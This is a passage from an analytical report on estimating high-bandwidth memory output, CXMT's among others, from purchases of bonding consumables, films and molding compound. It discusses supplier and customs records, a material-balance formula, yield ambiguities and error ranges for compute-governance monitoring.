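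This matters because Popa's report gives CXMT's yield as 20% to 30% without separating bad dies from failed stacks. In the example, an overall yield of 24.5% could mean that 35% of the dies are good and 70% of the stacks work, or the reverse. Either way, the factory gets about 178,000 working stacks from its 10,000 wafers, but in the second case it bonds twice as many dies and wears out twice as many nozzles. A monitor who knew only the overall yield could apply it to film orders, but applying it to nozzle orders would subtract the bad dies twice.

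The comparison depends on the accuracy of the figure for nozzle life. If that figure were wrong by 30% in either direction, the 35% in the example could be anything from about 25% to 46%. If it were assumed or taken from a supplier's brochure, the error could easily be larger than the yield itself, so the monitor would first have to measure nozzle life on that line. Collets have the same problem, and some machines also pick up dies that they then reject.

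### Molding compound and flux

MR-MUF uses flux, a chemical that removes oxide so that solder can join to metal, and epoxy molding compound, the powder-filled resin that closes the gaps. These are the materials to count, since there is no film. The stack's height limit of 775 microns restricts how much compound can fit between the dies. TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026) cites EE Times for a die thickness of 30 microns in SK hynix's 16-high HBM4. That is more plausible than the roughly 50 microns from Lee's talk, since sixteen dies of that thickness would be 800 microns tall. Sixteen dies of 30 microns take up 480 microns, leaving at most 295 for the base die and all the gaps.

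A thickness of 295 microns over the HBM4 footprint gives a volume of about 40 mm³. A million stacks would therefore hold at most 40 litres of compound between their dies, or about 80 kg assuming a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre. The factory uses more because the compound also surrounds the stack and some is wasted. The extra amount depends on the mold, and a monitor would have to measure it on the line.

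The amount of compound in the gaps depends on their size as well as the number of dies. SK hynix's 16-high stack needs a third less compound between its dies than the 12-high one, because the gaps Lee described are half the size and sixteen of them hold only as much as eight full-size ones. A monitor who kept using the 12-high figure would underestimate the number of stacks by a third, at least for the part of the compound that goes into the gaps. The spacing can also change within a generation. TrendForce has described an SK hynix plan to thicken some of the upper dies and narrow the gaps.

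Molding compound has an advantage over film because the factory adds it only after stacking. Dies that fail on the wafer use none, so the amount used follows the number of stacks molded, and the monitor needs only the stacking yield to estimate the number of working stacks. On an MR-MUF line, though, compound and nozzles would give much the same information, so the monitor would learn little about the share of good dies by comparing them.

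The larger difficulty is that molding compound also encases most ordinary chips, and even the special grades have other uses. SK hynix (2025) announced that it was shipping mobile DRAM in a new compound with 3.5 times the thermal conductivity, so an order for a heat-conducting grade doesn't show that the buyer is making HBM. TrendForce reports that phone processors already use a molding compound ingredient from Samsung SDI and a paint company, and that memory for AI servers is planned next. TC-NCF stacks contain molding compound as well. *Predicting reliability behavior in HBM packages through numerical simulation*, a paper by Samsung engineers (O, Hong and colleagues), describes an HBM package in which film fills the gaps and the compound touches the film's edges.

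Price and form may help to distinguish orders of molding compound for HBM from other orders. *先进封装+HBM拉动封装材料产业链量价齐升* (2025), a Chinese broker's report, says that SK hynix injects a liquid compound into the gaps of its HBM, whereas some other advanced packages need granules. It also cites a Chinese compound maker's figures, which show that grades for advanced packaging cost five to six times as much as high-performance grades and more than ten times as much as basic ones. An order for expensive liquid compound is therefore a better sign of HBM than an order for molding compound in general. But the buyer could still be using it for another advanced package, and 80 kg would be easy to miss among a large packaging plant's purchases.

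Flux is a worse measure because makers of many kinds of soldered chips buy it, and the amount used per die depends on how the factory applies it. If the bonder dips each die into a tray, for example, the operator has to replace the flux as it dries, no matter how many dies pass through. The cleaning solution that factories may buy to remove flux residue is no more specific to HBM. Flux orders could support an estimate based on molding compound, but a monitor shouldn't calculate output from them alone.

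### Which process CXMT uses

The choice between film and compound matters most in China. Digitimes' *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported in November 2025 that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 using MR-MUF, which uses no film. If that is right, a monitor who watched only NCF would miss CXMT's output entirely. Wang and colleagues forecast 30,000 HBM wafers a month for the end of 2026, which would give about 530,000 8-high stacks a month at their yields and the die size used above. A TC-NCF line of that size would use about 3,100 m² of film a month.

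The Digitimes report does not settle the question. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues still called it debatable which process CXMT was using. Ten days later, *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (백 and 안, 2026), a Hana Securities report, said the process was not known and added that a Chinese equipment maker was trying to bring a bonder for TC-NCF into mass production. Both reports also say CXMT may have skipped HBM3 and gone straight to HBM3E. If so, a process chosen for HBM3 may not have carried over. MR-MUF is more likely, because it is the only process that any of these sources names as CXMT's choice, but a monitor should watch both film and compound.

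Examining one finished stack would probably show whether that product was made with film or MR-MUF. O and colleagues note that film creates boundaries in the package, between the layers of film and where the film meets the molding compound. A laboratory should be able to see these boundaries in a cross-section under a microscope. In an MR-MUF stack, the same compound would fill the gaps and surround the dies. According to Popa, CXMT has already sent samples to several Chinese chip designers in two versions, one of them meant to improve yield. The monitor would also need to test stacks from volume production, in case the process had changed.

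### Fluxless and hybrid bonding

TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet DealSite, reports that in late 2025 SK hynix evaluated removing flux from MR-MUF for all of its 16-high HBM4 but found the results disappointing. The company now plans to keep its existing process for the 16-high versions of both HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E. It expects to need a new process for stacks of more than 20 layers, and it sees fluxless bonding as a step towards hybrid bonding.

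A fluxless line would still buy molding compound and might also buy whatever replaces the flux. Eitan contrasts formic acid vapor, which can leave salts that the factory has to wash off, with ASMPT's plasma, which produces only water vapor. A monitor would find little to count with either method, since formic acid is a common industrial chemical and the plasma method leaves no residue to clean.

Hybrid bonding would remove nearly all the materials that now go between the dies, because it leaves no gap to fill. The factory would still buy slurry and pads to polish the wafers flat. But chip factories polish wafers at many other stages, and An and Zhao describe polishing equipment that HBM makers already use for through-silicon vias. A monitor could therefore learn little from slurry orders about how many stacks a factory had bonded. If the factory still placed dies one at a time, it would still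 wear out collets and nozzles, and these would become the monitor's best evidence. Heaters would matter less, because the bonder would no longer have to melt solder for each die.

### Who makes the materials

Packaging materials as a whole come from many suppliers. The six largest makers of packaging materials and substrates have a combined market share of 31%, according to *先端半導体パッケージング技術開発を加速するオープンイノベーション戦略* (阿部, 2025), a presentation by an executive at the Japanese chemical company Resonac. By comparison, the six largest makers of equipment for wafer processing, the stage before packaging, hold 96% of their market.

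NCF for HBM is an exception. The same presentation lists Resonac's 2024 share of a material "for HBM" as 100%, and that material is almost certainly NCF. If this is right, Resonac's sales records would cover every TC-NCF line, and a monitor with access to them could compare each customer's film purchases with its declared output. But the figure comes from Resonac's own data and may leave out small or experimental purchases. Henkel also markets its film for stacked memory, so Resonac's customers have at least one possible alternative.

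According to Bailey, Resonac decided to spend 15 billion yen on raising its capacity for NCF and for thermal sheets, which carry heat away from finished chips, to between 3.5 and 5 times the previous level. The new facilities were to open in stages from 2024. Bailey gives no separate figure for film and no capacity in square metres, so the expansion can't be converted into a number of stacks. But it does make a film shortage unlikely to limit HBM output the way a bonder shortage might.

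NCF can also be confused in order records with die-bonding film, an older adhesive that attaches chips in many ordinary packages. Bailey calls it the predecessor of NCF, and Resonac makes both. Even a correctly labelled order for NCF could be for a product other than HBM, since Guino and Bai recommend Henkel's film for packages that place several different chips side by side. The monitor would need the supplier's product code and the film's thickness to tell these orders apart.

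Namics, another Japanese company, is the best-documented supplier of MR-MUF materials. TrendForce reports that its exclusive agreement with SK hynix on these materials was close to expiring in January 2026. During the agreement, sales of the materials should have been a good guide to SK hynix's output. Once it ends, Namics may be free to sell them to other memory makers, and SK hynix may buy from other suppliers. A monitor would then have to track several companies' sales instead of one company's. The broker's report names Sumitomo Bakelite and Resonac as the main foreign competitors in molding compound in China, and estimates that local firms supply only 10% to 20% of the high-performance grades.

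## Finding and reading the order records

Once a monitor has chosen a part or material, it needs to know who bought it, exactly which product and how much they bought, and at which site they used it. Suppliers' sales ledgers contain most of this information, but suppliers keep them confidential. Public sources, mainly customs statistics and company accounts, combine many products into totals by value or weight. They can show that chip packaging in a country is growing, but not how many HBM stacks the country makes.

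### What each source records

Bonder makers probably have the best records. Companies such as Besi and Hanmi service their machines after selling them, so they should know where each machine is, and an order for spare parts will usually refer to a particular machine. But their records are complete only for parts that nobody else sells. A factory may have to buy a tool holder from the bonder maker, for example, but many firms sell collets.

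An independent maker of nozzles or collets knows less about the machine but often more about the product, because it may work from the customer's drawing, which gives the die size. If it sells through a distributor, it may not know which factory uses the part.

Heater makers are often a step further back in the supply chain because they may sell to the bonder maker, which builds some heaters into new machines and sells others as spares. A monitor who added the heater maker's sales to the bonder maker's sales of spares would count some heaters twice, and would also count heaters in new machines as replacements. Trade directories can help to find these firms. *MiCoCeramics Ltd*, a member profile from the industry association SEMI, gives the address of a Korean maker of ceramic parts for chip equipment, but lists no customers or sales.

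Makers of non-conductive film (NCF) need to record the width, thickness and length of each roll to fill an order, and a monitor needs the same figures to calculate the number of wafers. Few companies make NCF for HBM, so the monitor would need access to only a few ledgers.

Suppliers don't publish their ledgers, so the first four rows of this table are assumptions based on ordinary commercial practice.

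| Source | Part number | Quantity | Customer | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonder maker's ledger | Yes | Pieces | Yes | Usually, from service records |
| Nozzle or collet maker's ledger | Yes, often with the die size | Pieces | Yes, unless a distributor buys | Delivery address |
| Heater maker's ledger | Yes | Pieces | Often the bonder maker | Rarely |
| Film maker's ledger | Yes, with width and thickness | Area or length | Yes, unless a distributor buys | Delivery address |
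| Published customs statistics | No | Weight and value | No | Country only |
| Company accounts | No | Value | Rarely | Country at best |

### Micro-Mechanics and its sales in China

Micro-Mechanics, a listed company in Singapore, is an example of how much a monitor can learn from public accounts. It makes small consumable tools for assembling and testing chips, and is developing new rubbers for advanced packaging. Micro-Mechanics (2026) reports that sales of consumable tools rose 19.8% to S$60.4 million in the year to June 2026. The company has more than 600 customers and five plants, in Singapore, Malaysia, China, the Philippines and the United States.

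Micro-Mechanics also publishes its sales by country. The table uses its *Condensed Interim Financial Statements* for the periods ending September 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. The last two give running totals for the financial year, so the figure for the second or third quarter is that period's total minus the previous one.

| Sales to customers in China | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
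|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | S$5.07 million | S$6.05 million | +19% |
| October to December | S$5.32 million | S$6.81 million | +28% |
| January to March | S$4.61 million | S$5.92 million | +28% |

Over the nine months, Micro-Mechanics' sales in China rose by 25%, while its sales in all other countries together rose by 5%. China accounted for about 70% of the company's growth. Micro-Mechanics expected strong sales there to continue because Chinese firms were trying to make more chips at home. Volume may have grown less than sales, because the yuan gained 4.7% against the Singapore dollar over the period, which would raise the sales total if customers paid in yuan.

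A monitor could reasonably conclude that Chinese factories were assembling and testing more chips, but couldn't tell whether any of those chips were HBM. Micro-Mechanics' country figures combine consumable tools with parts for wafer-processing machines. This has little effect on the China figures, since the company sells the machine parts mainly to the United States and Singapore. The larger problem is that the consumable tools are used in many kinds of packaging and testing, and the accounts don't divide them by type. In its accounts for the year to June 2027, the company will describe its consumable tools business as focused on advanced packaging, assembly and testing, but this description covers the same products and won't make the HBM share any easier to find.

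HBM would also be a tiny part of the total. Suppose CXMT reached the forecast of 30,000 HBM wafers a month, with 35% of the dies good enough to stack. It would bond about 18 million dies a quarter, using up 91 collets if each lasted 200,000 cycles, or 914 if each lasted 20,000. At S$100 each, they would cost between S$9,000 and S$91,000. The price and the lifetimes are assumptions. Even if Micro-Mechanics supplied all the collets, they would make up at most 1.5% of its sales in China in the quarter to March 2026. Those sales had fallen by S$888,000 from the previous quarter, almost ten times S$91,000, so CXMT could start or stop making HBM without any visible effect on the accounts.

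Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, although it need not name the customer. Micro-Mechanics had one such customer in the nine months to March 2025 and none a year later, so no customer bought more than about S$5.4 million of its products in the later period. That limit is far too high to help estimate HBM output. The rule could be more useful for a small supplier that depended on one memory maker.

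### Whether parts sales follow factory use

Estimating output from parts orders works only if factories buy more parts when they run their machines harder. Two large equipment makers report sales of parts or consumables separately from machine sales, and both attribute recent increases to customers' use of the machines.

Kulicke & Soffa makes wire bonders and thermocompression bonders, and reports spare parts, wire-bonding tips and services under a separate aftermarket division. In the quarter to 3 January 2026, this division's sales were 14% higher than a year earlier. In AllMind's *KLIC Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company attributed the rise to more production and better utilization, meaning customers used more of their installed machines. Kulicke & Soffa (2026) reports that total revenue rose 20% in the same quarter, from $166.1 million to $199.6 million.

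OpenCapital, a financial data site, puts the revenue of Kulicke & Soffa's aftermarket division at $205 million in 2021 and $156 million in 2025, a fall of 24%. Kulicke & Soffa's *2025 Annual Report* describes an extended period of weaker demand in several of the company's markets. The fall in revenue fits with idle machines needing fewer parts, but the company may also have cut prices or lost customers to cheaper suppliers. A monitor who saw only the revenue couldn't tell these causes apart.

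Total revenue is a poor substitute for the aftermarket figure. Kulicke & Soffa's revenue rose from $148.4 million in the quarter ending in summer 2025 to $330.4 million in the quarter ending in July 2026. Its aftermarket division averaged about $39 million a quarter in 2025, so most of the increase must have come from machines, which add capacity but not necessarily throughput.

Disco, a Japanese company, makes the saws and grinders that cut and thin wafers, and the blades and grinding wheels that wear out in them. HBM makers use these tools, but so do many other chipmakers. Disco (2026) reports record sales of these consumables in October to December 2025 and attributes them partly to customers' operating rates. Yet Japan IR's *Disco Corporation* reports that the company's total shipments that quarter, including machines, were 0.8% lower than a year earlier. Consumables therefore grew while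 machine shipments were probably flat or falling.

Equipment and consumables also rose by very different amounts in April to June 2025. *Disco reports strong Q1 results, forecasts Q2 shipment decline*, a report on Investing.com, puts the increase from the previous quarter at 28% for equipment and 5% for consumables. The equipment figure was exaggerated because some customers had taken delivery of machines late and others early. The gap is still encouraging for a monitor, who wants parts sales to reflect throughput and not just the arrival of new machines.

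Neither company publishes its customers' utilization alongside its parts sales, so nobody can calculate from these figures whether 10% more use leads to 5%, 10% or 15% more orders. The explanations also come from company managers, who may favour a simple account of a good quarter. Other causes contribute too. According to Quartr's *Disco (6146) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, favourable exchange rates as well as higher operating rates lifted consumables to another record in April to June 2026. Micro-Mechanics attributed its 7.9% rise in consumable sales in the quarter to September 2025 mainly to a better mix of products, which could mean that customers bought more expensive tools rather than more tools.

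The best evidence on timing is the fall in Micro-Mechanics' Chinese sales around Lunar New Year. In both 2025 and 2026, sales in January to March were 13% lower than in the previous quarter. Sales to all other countries rose over the same period, by 3% in 2025 and 7% in 2026, so the cause was probably specific to China. Micro-Mechanics attributes the 2026 fall in its worldwide consumable sales to lower production over the holiday. If customers had only closed their purchasing offices while the machines kept running, they would have had until the end of March to catch up on orders. Lower use is therefore the more likely explanation, though some customers may have bought ahead in December.

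Sales thus seem to respond within the same quarter, but quarterly figures can't show whether the delay is two days or two months. They can also include goods shipped in an earlier quarter. Disco counts a sale only after the customer has inspected the goods, and Japan IR explains that the company also publishes shipments because they follow the market more closely. A monitor should therefore ask suppliers for the dates they shipped goods, not the dates they recorded revenue.

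Orders may also track output less closely at a single factory than across all of a supplier's customers. When a supplier has hundreds of customers, one factory's large order hardly affects total sales. But an HBM line that uses 17 heaters a year might buy them in two batches, so its orders in any one quarter would be a poor guide to how much it had made. The type of part may matter too. A grinding wheel wears down as it cuts, but a nozzle may fail because adhesive has built up on it, so nozzle orders may track output less closely. The figures from Disco and Kulicke & Soffa therefore support the general idea that orders track output, but a monitor would still have to measure how closely they do so on an HBM line.

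### Why customs codes are too coarse

Countries classify traded goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. The first six digits of each code are the same in every country that uses the system. Heading 8486 covers machines for making semiconductors and flat-panel displays, and 8486.90 covers their parts and accessories. A bond head falls into the same category as parts for lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers, and parts for furnaces that grow silicon crystals. Countries can add their own digits for more detail, but a national code would be of little use here unless it separated TC bonders from other machines.

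Value and weight don't help identify HBM parts in such a broad category. Assuming a nozzle weighs 20 grams, the 80 nozzles for a million 8-high stacks would weigh 1.6 kilograms. One replacement assembly for a large wafer-processing machine could weigh a hundred times as much as all 80 and cost more. A small error in another company's declaration could obscure a year's nozzle shipments.

Many of the parts may not appear under 8486.90. The Harmonized System places ceramic machine parts in the ceramics chapter and soft-rubber machine parts in the rubber chapter, and electric heating elements have their own code. So a silicon carbide nozzle, a rubber collet tip and a ceramic heater from the same bonder could have three different codes, none of them for semiconductor equipment. Film and molding compound fall under plastics or adhesives, together with products unrelated to chips. Importers also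 disagree about how to classify unusual parts, and a change of customs broker could move a factory's purchases from one code to another.

Customs declarations are more useful than the statistics compiled from them. A declaration names the importer and describes the goods, and the attached invoice often has a part number. A cooperative customs authority could search these records for known suppliers and part numbers. But the authority belongs to the importing state, which may be the one the monitor suspects. The exporting state's records are more independent, though they may show only the first foreign buyer.

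### Distributors and third countries

The first buyer is often not the user. EdgarTools' *Kulicke & Soffa Industries Inc*, a summary of the company's filings, lists both direct sales and sales through agents and distributors. Suppose an American maker sells 100 nozzles to a distributor in Singapore, which sends 60 to China and 40 to Malaysia. If the maker doesn't know about the resale, American export statistics will show all 100 going to Singapore. Chinese import statistics usually record where goods were made, so they will show 60 from the United States. A monitor who compared American exports to China with Chinese imports from the United States would find a gap of 60, even though nobody had misreported anything.

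Company accounts may also assign a sale to the buyer's country and not to the country where the part ends up. Micro-Mechanics divides its revenue by customer location, so if a packaging company bought tools through its head office in Singapore and used them in China, the sale could count as Singaporean. Even a supplier's own country totals need checking, because suppliers make mistakes. In its 2026 accounts, Micro-Mechanics corrected the previous year's figures because it had confused some sales in Malaysia and Taiwan, though the error didn't affect the figures for China.

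Customs records can miss parts that are made and sold in the same country. For example, when a foreign supplier's Chinese plant makes a tool for a Chinese customer, customs may record the imported raw material but not the finished tool.

Export licences could close part of this gap. A state that licensed exports of HBM nozzles could require exporters to name the final user and site, and distributors to report every resale. This would work best for parts that few firms make and that fit only one product, such as nozzles for a particular HBM die. For ordinary rubber collets, the state would have to process thousands of licences for factories that don't make HBM.

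### The minimum record

A monitor needs only some of the details in a supplier's ledger. Prices, for example, add little once the number of parts is known. For a wear part, a usable entry might record 40 nozzles of a given part number, for a 10 × 11 mm die, shipped on 3 March and received on 12 March at a named factory, all new and all for replacement. For film, the entry would give the thickness, width and length instead of the number of pieces.

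The monitor must be able to trace the part number to a drawing or specification, because only that shows what the part fits. The site matters as much as the customer's name, since a company such as Samsung or CXMT may package several products in different places. The total for a site is enough if the site makes only HBM, but if it also makes other chips, the monitor needs the serial number of the bonder that received the part.

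The entry must also show whether a part was a replacement or came with a new machine, and whether it was new or repaired. Suppose a factory received 100 heaters in a year, of which 50 were spares it bought new, 30 came inside new bonders, and 20 were its own heaters returned after repair. A monitor who treated all 100 as new replacements could estimate twice the true output. The repaired heaters still add bond cycles, so the monitor should count them separately.

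The record must also include the opening and closing stock, taken from an inspection or from a declaration that inspectors can check. If the factory that received 40 nozzles began with 10 in its stores and ended with 25, it put only 25 into service.

Finally, the records must cover every supplier of the part. If a factory buys a quarter of its nozzles from a firm outside the system, the estimate of its output will be a quarter too low. Collecting the same information from suppliers and factories would expose some omissions. If a supplier ships 40 nozzles and the factory's receiving log shows 30, inspectors know which delivery to ask about. But this comparison can't reveal nozzles from a domestic workshop if neither the workshop nor the factory reports them.

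## Calculating the number of stacks from the orders

Once the monitor knows what a factory bought and what it held in stock, it can calculate the number of working stacks from deliveries in three lines of arithmetic. The stacking yield and the part life cause most of the difficulty. Published yields often cover more than stacking, and any error in the part life passes directly into the result.

### Parts used

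The calculation starts with a material balance, a method that nuclear safeguards inspectors use to check whether states divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency add a plant's receipts to its opening stock, subtract its shipments and compare the result with the stock they find at the end. They call any difference "material unaccounted for", which should be zero apart from measurement error.

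A memory factory doesn't ship its old nozzles to customers, so the balance for a wear part is simpler:

U = S₀ + R − S₁

where U is the number of parts used, S₀ is the opening stock, R is the receipts and S₁ is the closing stock. The stocks include any that the factory hides, but not the parts fitted in machines. If a factory starts the year with 14 nozzles in its stores, receives 60 and ends with 17, it has used 57.

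This version treats every nozzle that leaves the stores as worn out. If the factory sent ten of the 57 to another site, the monitor would attribute the stacks made with them to the wrong site, although the national total would still be right. Inspectors could detect the transfer by also counting the discarded nozzles, because they would find only 47.

### Bond cycles and working stacks

The other two lines are

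C = U × L

N = C × y₂ / H

where C is the number of bond cycles, L is the mean part life in cycles, y₂ is the stacking yield, H is the number of dies the bonder places in each stack and N is the number of working stacks. Together they give N = U × L × y₂ / H.

L has to be the average life of all the parts the factory replaced, including any that a technician chipped while fitting them. If nozzles normally last 200,000 cycles but one in ten breaks almost at once, L is about 180,000. A supplier's advertised life may leave out such breakages, or it may be a minimum that most parts exceed.

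H is eight for an 8-high stack if the base dies stay in their wafer while the bonder adds the memory dies. If the factory cuts out the base dies first and places them with the same machine, H is nine. The product name isn't enough to determine H, because an HBM3E stack can have eight or twelve memory dies, according to Tom's Hardware. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, gives eight layers for CXMT's version. A monitor should confirm that by taking a stack apart, because using eight for a 12-high product would overstate output by 50%.

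### A plant that makes a million stacks a year

Suppose a plant makes one million working 8-high stacks a year at a stacking yield of 70%. It has to start about 1.43 million stacks. Each takes eight bond cycles, so the plant needs about 11.4 million cycles a year. The table shows how many parts those cycles would use up.

| Part | Mean life in cycles | Basis of the life | Parts used per year | Working stacks per part |
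|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool holder, longer-lived design | 2,000,000 | Supplier's slides, 2016 | About 6 | 175,000 |
| Ceramic heater | 460,000 | Heater maker's test | About 25 | 40,000 |
| Nozzle | 200,000 | Assumed | About 57 | 17,500 |
| Tool holder, shorter-lived design | 30,000 | Supplier's slides, 2016 | About 380 | 2,600 |

The monitor can estimate working stacks by multiplying the number of nozzles ordered by the figure in the last column. At 17,500 stacks per nozzle, the 57 nozzles in the earlier example imply 997,500 working stacks.

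The same column shows the effect of a miscount. A monitor who overlooked one long-lived holder would miss 175,000 stacks, enough memory for almost 22,000 Blackwell-type processors. Overlooking one nozzle would leave out a tenth as many.

### Which yield to use

If the factory removes bad dies before bonding, they never reach a nozzle, so only the stacking yield belongs in the formula. A factory with poor wafers has little choice but to remove the bad dies. If 30% of its dies were good and it stacked them untested, all eight dies would work in only 0.3⁸ of the stacks, or about 66 in a million. Repair circuits might rescue a few more, but too few to be commercially viable.

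News reports rarely specify which production stage a yield covers. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), the source of the yields of 20% to 30% for CXMT and about 70% for SK hynix, defines yield as the share of chips from a production line that meet specifications. That definition could cover making the dies, stacking them, or both.

HardverFokusz.hu splits CXMT's total yield, which it puts at 20%, into 30% for the front end (making the dies) and 70% for the back end (stacking and packaging). These numbers are consistent, since 0.30 × 0.70 is 0.21. But the item cites a Reuters article that contains no such split, and it says the back end raises the front-end yield by a further 70%, which makes no sense. The split is also close to the 35% and 70% that Wang and colleagues assumed in June for CXMT's older HBM3, so it may come from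 a model like theirs. Because the split is unverified, a monitor could use the 70% only as a starting assumption.

The 70% figure may be too high for CXMT. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, stacking, bonding and warping could limit Chinese output even when the dies are good, and package yields may improve slowly because the technology is new to CXMT.

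*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Morgan Stanley put CXMT's HBM3E yield at about 40%, while Nomura, two days earlier, had estimated about 25% after final testing. 林 compares the 40% with the earlier 20% to 30%, which suggests that both banks' estimates cover the whole process and that the banks disagree. The estimates would be consistent if Morgan Stanley's covered only the dies and Nomura's covered both the dies and stacking, which would imply a stacking yield of 62.5%.

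The next table shows the formula's result with each figure as y₂, for a factory that has completed 11.4 million bond cycles on 8-high stacks.

| Yield for CXMT | Reported by | Stage it covers | Working stacks if used as y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | Reuters | Unstated, probably both | 290,000 to 430,000 |
| About 25% | 林, from Nomura | After final test, probably both | 360,000 |
| About 40% | 林, from Morgan Stanley | Unstated | 570,000 |
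| 70% | HardverFokusz.hu | Back end only, unverified | 1,000,000 |

If the 70% yield is right, a monitor who used 20% instead would miss more than two-thirds of the output. Confusing the two yields would therefore help a state that wants to exceed a limit.

SK hynix's figure has the same ambiguity. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) notes that neither SK hynix nor Samsung publishes its HBM3E yield, and that outside analyses put it at about 70%, or 80% at most. If 70% covers both stages, the stacking yield must be higher, for example about 84% if both stages have the same yield. 许's *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段* reports a different kind of yield, citing a Samsung executive who said that more than 70% of the company's HBM4E was passing reliability tests. That figure is for a product still in development, so it doesn't belong in the formula either.

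Yields also change fast. 快科技 cites reports that Samsung and SK hynix began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of only 10% to 20%, and expects CXMT to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. When yields rise this fast, the monitor should calculate output month by month. If a factory starts one million stacks in the first half of a year at a stacking yield of 40%, and three million in the second half at 70%, it makes 2.5 million working stacks. A monitor who applied the simple average of 55% to all four million would get 2.2 million.

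Taller stacks also need their own yield figure. If each added die has the same chance of failing, a yield of 70% for eight dies means 95.6% of the bonds succeed. The yield would then be 59% for twelve dies and 49% for sixteen. A monitor who kept using 70% after a factory moved to 12-high stacks would overestimate its output by about 20%, even with the right value of H.

### Chance variation and errors in the mean life

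Even when the monitor knows the mean life exactly, individual nozzles last for different times, so two factories with the same output will use slightly different numbers. As a share of the total, the error this causes is roughly

(s / L) / √U

where s is the standard deviation of the part lives. If nozzles last 200,000 cycles on average with a standard deviation of 100,000 (both assumed), the relative spread s / L is 50%. For 57 nozzles the error is then about 7%. For 570 it is about 2%, and for six long-lived holders it is about 20%.

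The spread in nozzle life depends on how the factory decides to replace parts. If a machine discards each nozzle after a fixed number of uses, nozzle life hardly varies and the error almost disappears. If nozzles fail at random regardless of age, the spread is about 100%, which doubles the errors above. The formula also assumes that nozzles fail independently. One bad batch of film could foul twenty at once, and a count of 57 would then give the monitor much less information than 57 independent failures would.

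An error in the mean life doesn't shrink as the number of nozzles grows. If the monitor uses 200,000 cycles but the nozzles on this line last 260,000 on average, true output is 30% above the estimate, whether the count is 570 nozzles or 5,700. Counting over more years or at more factories with the same nozzles makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't reduce this error.

### Worn parts, rework and other products

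Parts already in the machines complicate the balance, because each bond head holds a partly used nozzle at the start of the period and another at the end. On a steady line the two mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.41 × √M parts, where M is the number of heads (0.41 is the standard deviation of the difference between two fractions that can each be anything from zero to one). If the invented plant has four bonders with two heads each, the error is 1.2 nozzles, or 2% of the 57.

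The effect can make the estimate very inaccurate for a part with a long life. Each of the eight heads completes about 1.4 million cycles a year. If the plant is new and its tool holders last two million cycles, it could make a million working stacks in its first year without replacing any holders, and the formula would give an output of zero. If the bonder counts the cycles each fitted part has done, inspectors can avoid this error by reading the counts at the start and end of the period.

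Some bond cycles don't lead to a saleable HBM stack at all. After changing a nozzle, operators may bond dummy dies to check the fit. A machine may press a die a second time. Reuters says low yields force makers to discard or rework a large share of their chips, so such cycles could be common at CXMT. The factory may also use its bonders to package processors. To allow for all this, the monitor multiplies by q, the share of cycles that go into HBM stacks meant for sale:

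N = U × L × q × y₂ / H

Assuming 5% of the cycles went to trials and rework, q is 0.95 and the estimate from the 57 nozzles falls from 997,500 to about 950,000. On a line still in trial production, q could be far lower. A state close to its limit would have a reason to declare a low q, so inspectors should ask what the other cycles produced. If the state says it used half of them for processors, it should be able to show inspectors those processors.

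Leaving out q always makes the estimate too high. Abandoned stacks make it too low, because the formula assumes that a failed stack uses as many cycles as a good one. If the bonder's camera finds a misplaced die halfway up, the factory may stop there and save the other four dies. If every failed stack in the invented plant ended after four dies, the same 11.4 million cycles would produce about 1.18 million working stacks instead of one million.

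### Combining the errors into a range

If the errors are independent and fairly small, the monitor can combine them by expressing each as a percentage and taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The table shows this calculation for the estimate of 950,000 stacks. The size of the error in the second row follows from the number of heads, but the other sizes are assumptions or depend on an assumption.

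| Source of error | Size (one standard deviation) | Shrinks as the monitor counts more parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in nozzle lives | 7% | Yes |
| Wear on nozzles fitted at the start and end | 2% | Yes, over a longer period |
| Mean nozzle life, L | 30% | No |
| Share of cycles for HBM, q | 5% | No |
| Stacking yield, y₂ | 10% | No |
| All combined | 33% | |

The error in the mean life makes up more than four-fifths of the sum of the squared errors. Eliminating every other error in the table would reduce the combined error only from 33% to 30%.

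Because the inputs are multiplied together, the estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it. Multiplying and dividing the estimate by a factor therefore gives a more accurate range than adding and subtracting a percentage. For two standard deviations, which should cover the true value about 95% of the time, the factor is e^(2 × 0.33), or about 1.9. This gives a range of about 490,000 to 1.8 million working stacks.

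An error of 30% is also optimistic for a part whose life nobody has measured on that line. If the nozzle life could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, that alone would widen the range to between about 320,000 and almost 2.9 million stacks. Published lives are at least this uncertain for most bonder parts, so an analyst could use them with the orders to estimate roughly how large an HBM programme is, but not to determine whether it had stayed under a limit.

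### Calibrating at a plant of known output

The monitor can get a much better estimate by measuring the number of stacks per part directly. During a calibration, inspectors stay at a plant long enough to count both the working stacks it makes and the parts it uses. If the plant makes 950,000 stacks and uses 57 nozzles, each nozzle corresponds to about 16,700 stacks. This ratio already includes the effects of L, q, y₂ and H, so the monitor doesn't need a separate value for each. After the inspectors leave, the monitor estimates output by multiplying nozzle counts by the same ratio.

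A short calibration isn't very accurate, because chance variation affects it too. In three months the plant would use about 14 nozzles, which gives an error of about 13% from chance and 8% from wear on the fitted nozzles, or 16% together. Calibrating for a full year would reduce the combined error to about 7%. The next year's count has its own error of 7%, so an estimate after a one-year calibration would have an error of about 10% if nothing at the plant had changed.

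The yield or the bonder's settings will usually have changed since the calibration. Allowing another 10% for this drift raises the error to 14%, and the range for 950,000 stacks becomes roughly 720,000 to 1.26 million, still much narrower than the range without calibration. The drift could easily exceed 10% at a plant whose yield is still climbing, and a move from 8-high to 12-high stacks would make the old ratio useless. The monitor would have to repeat the calibration after any change of product, bonder or nozzle.

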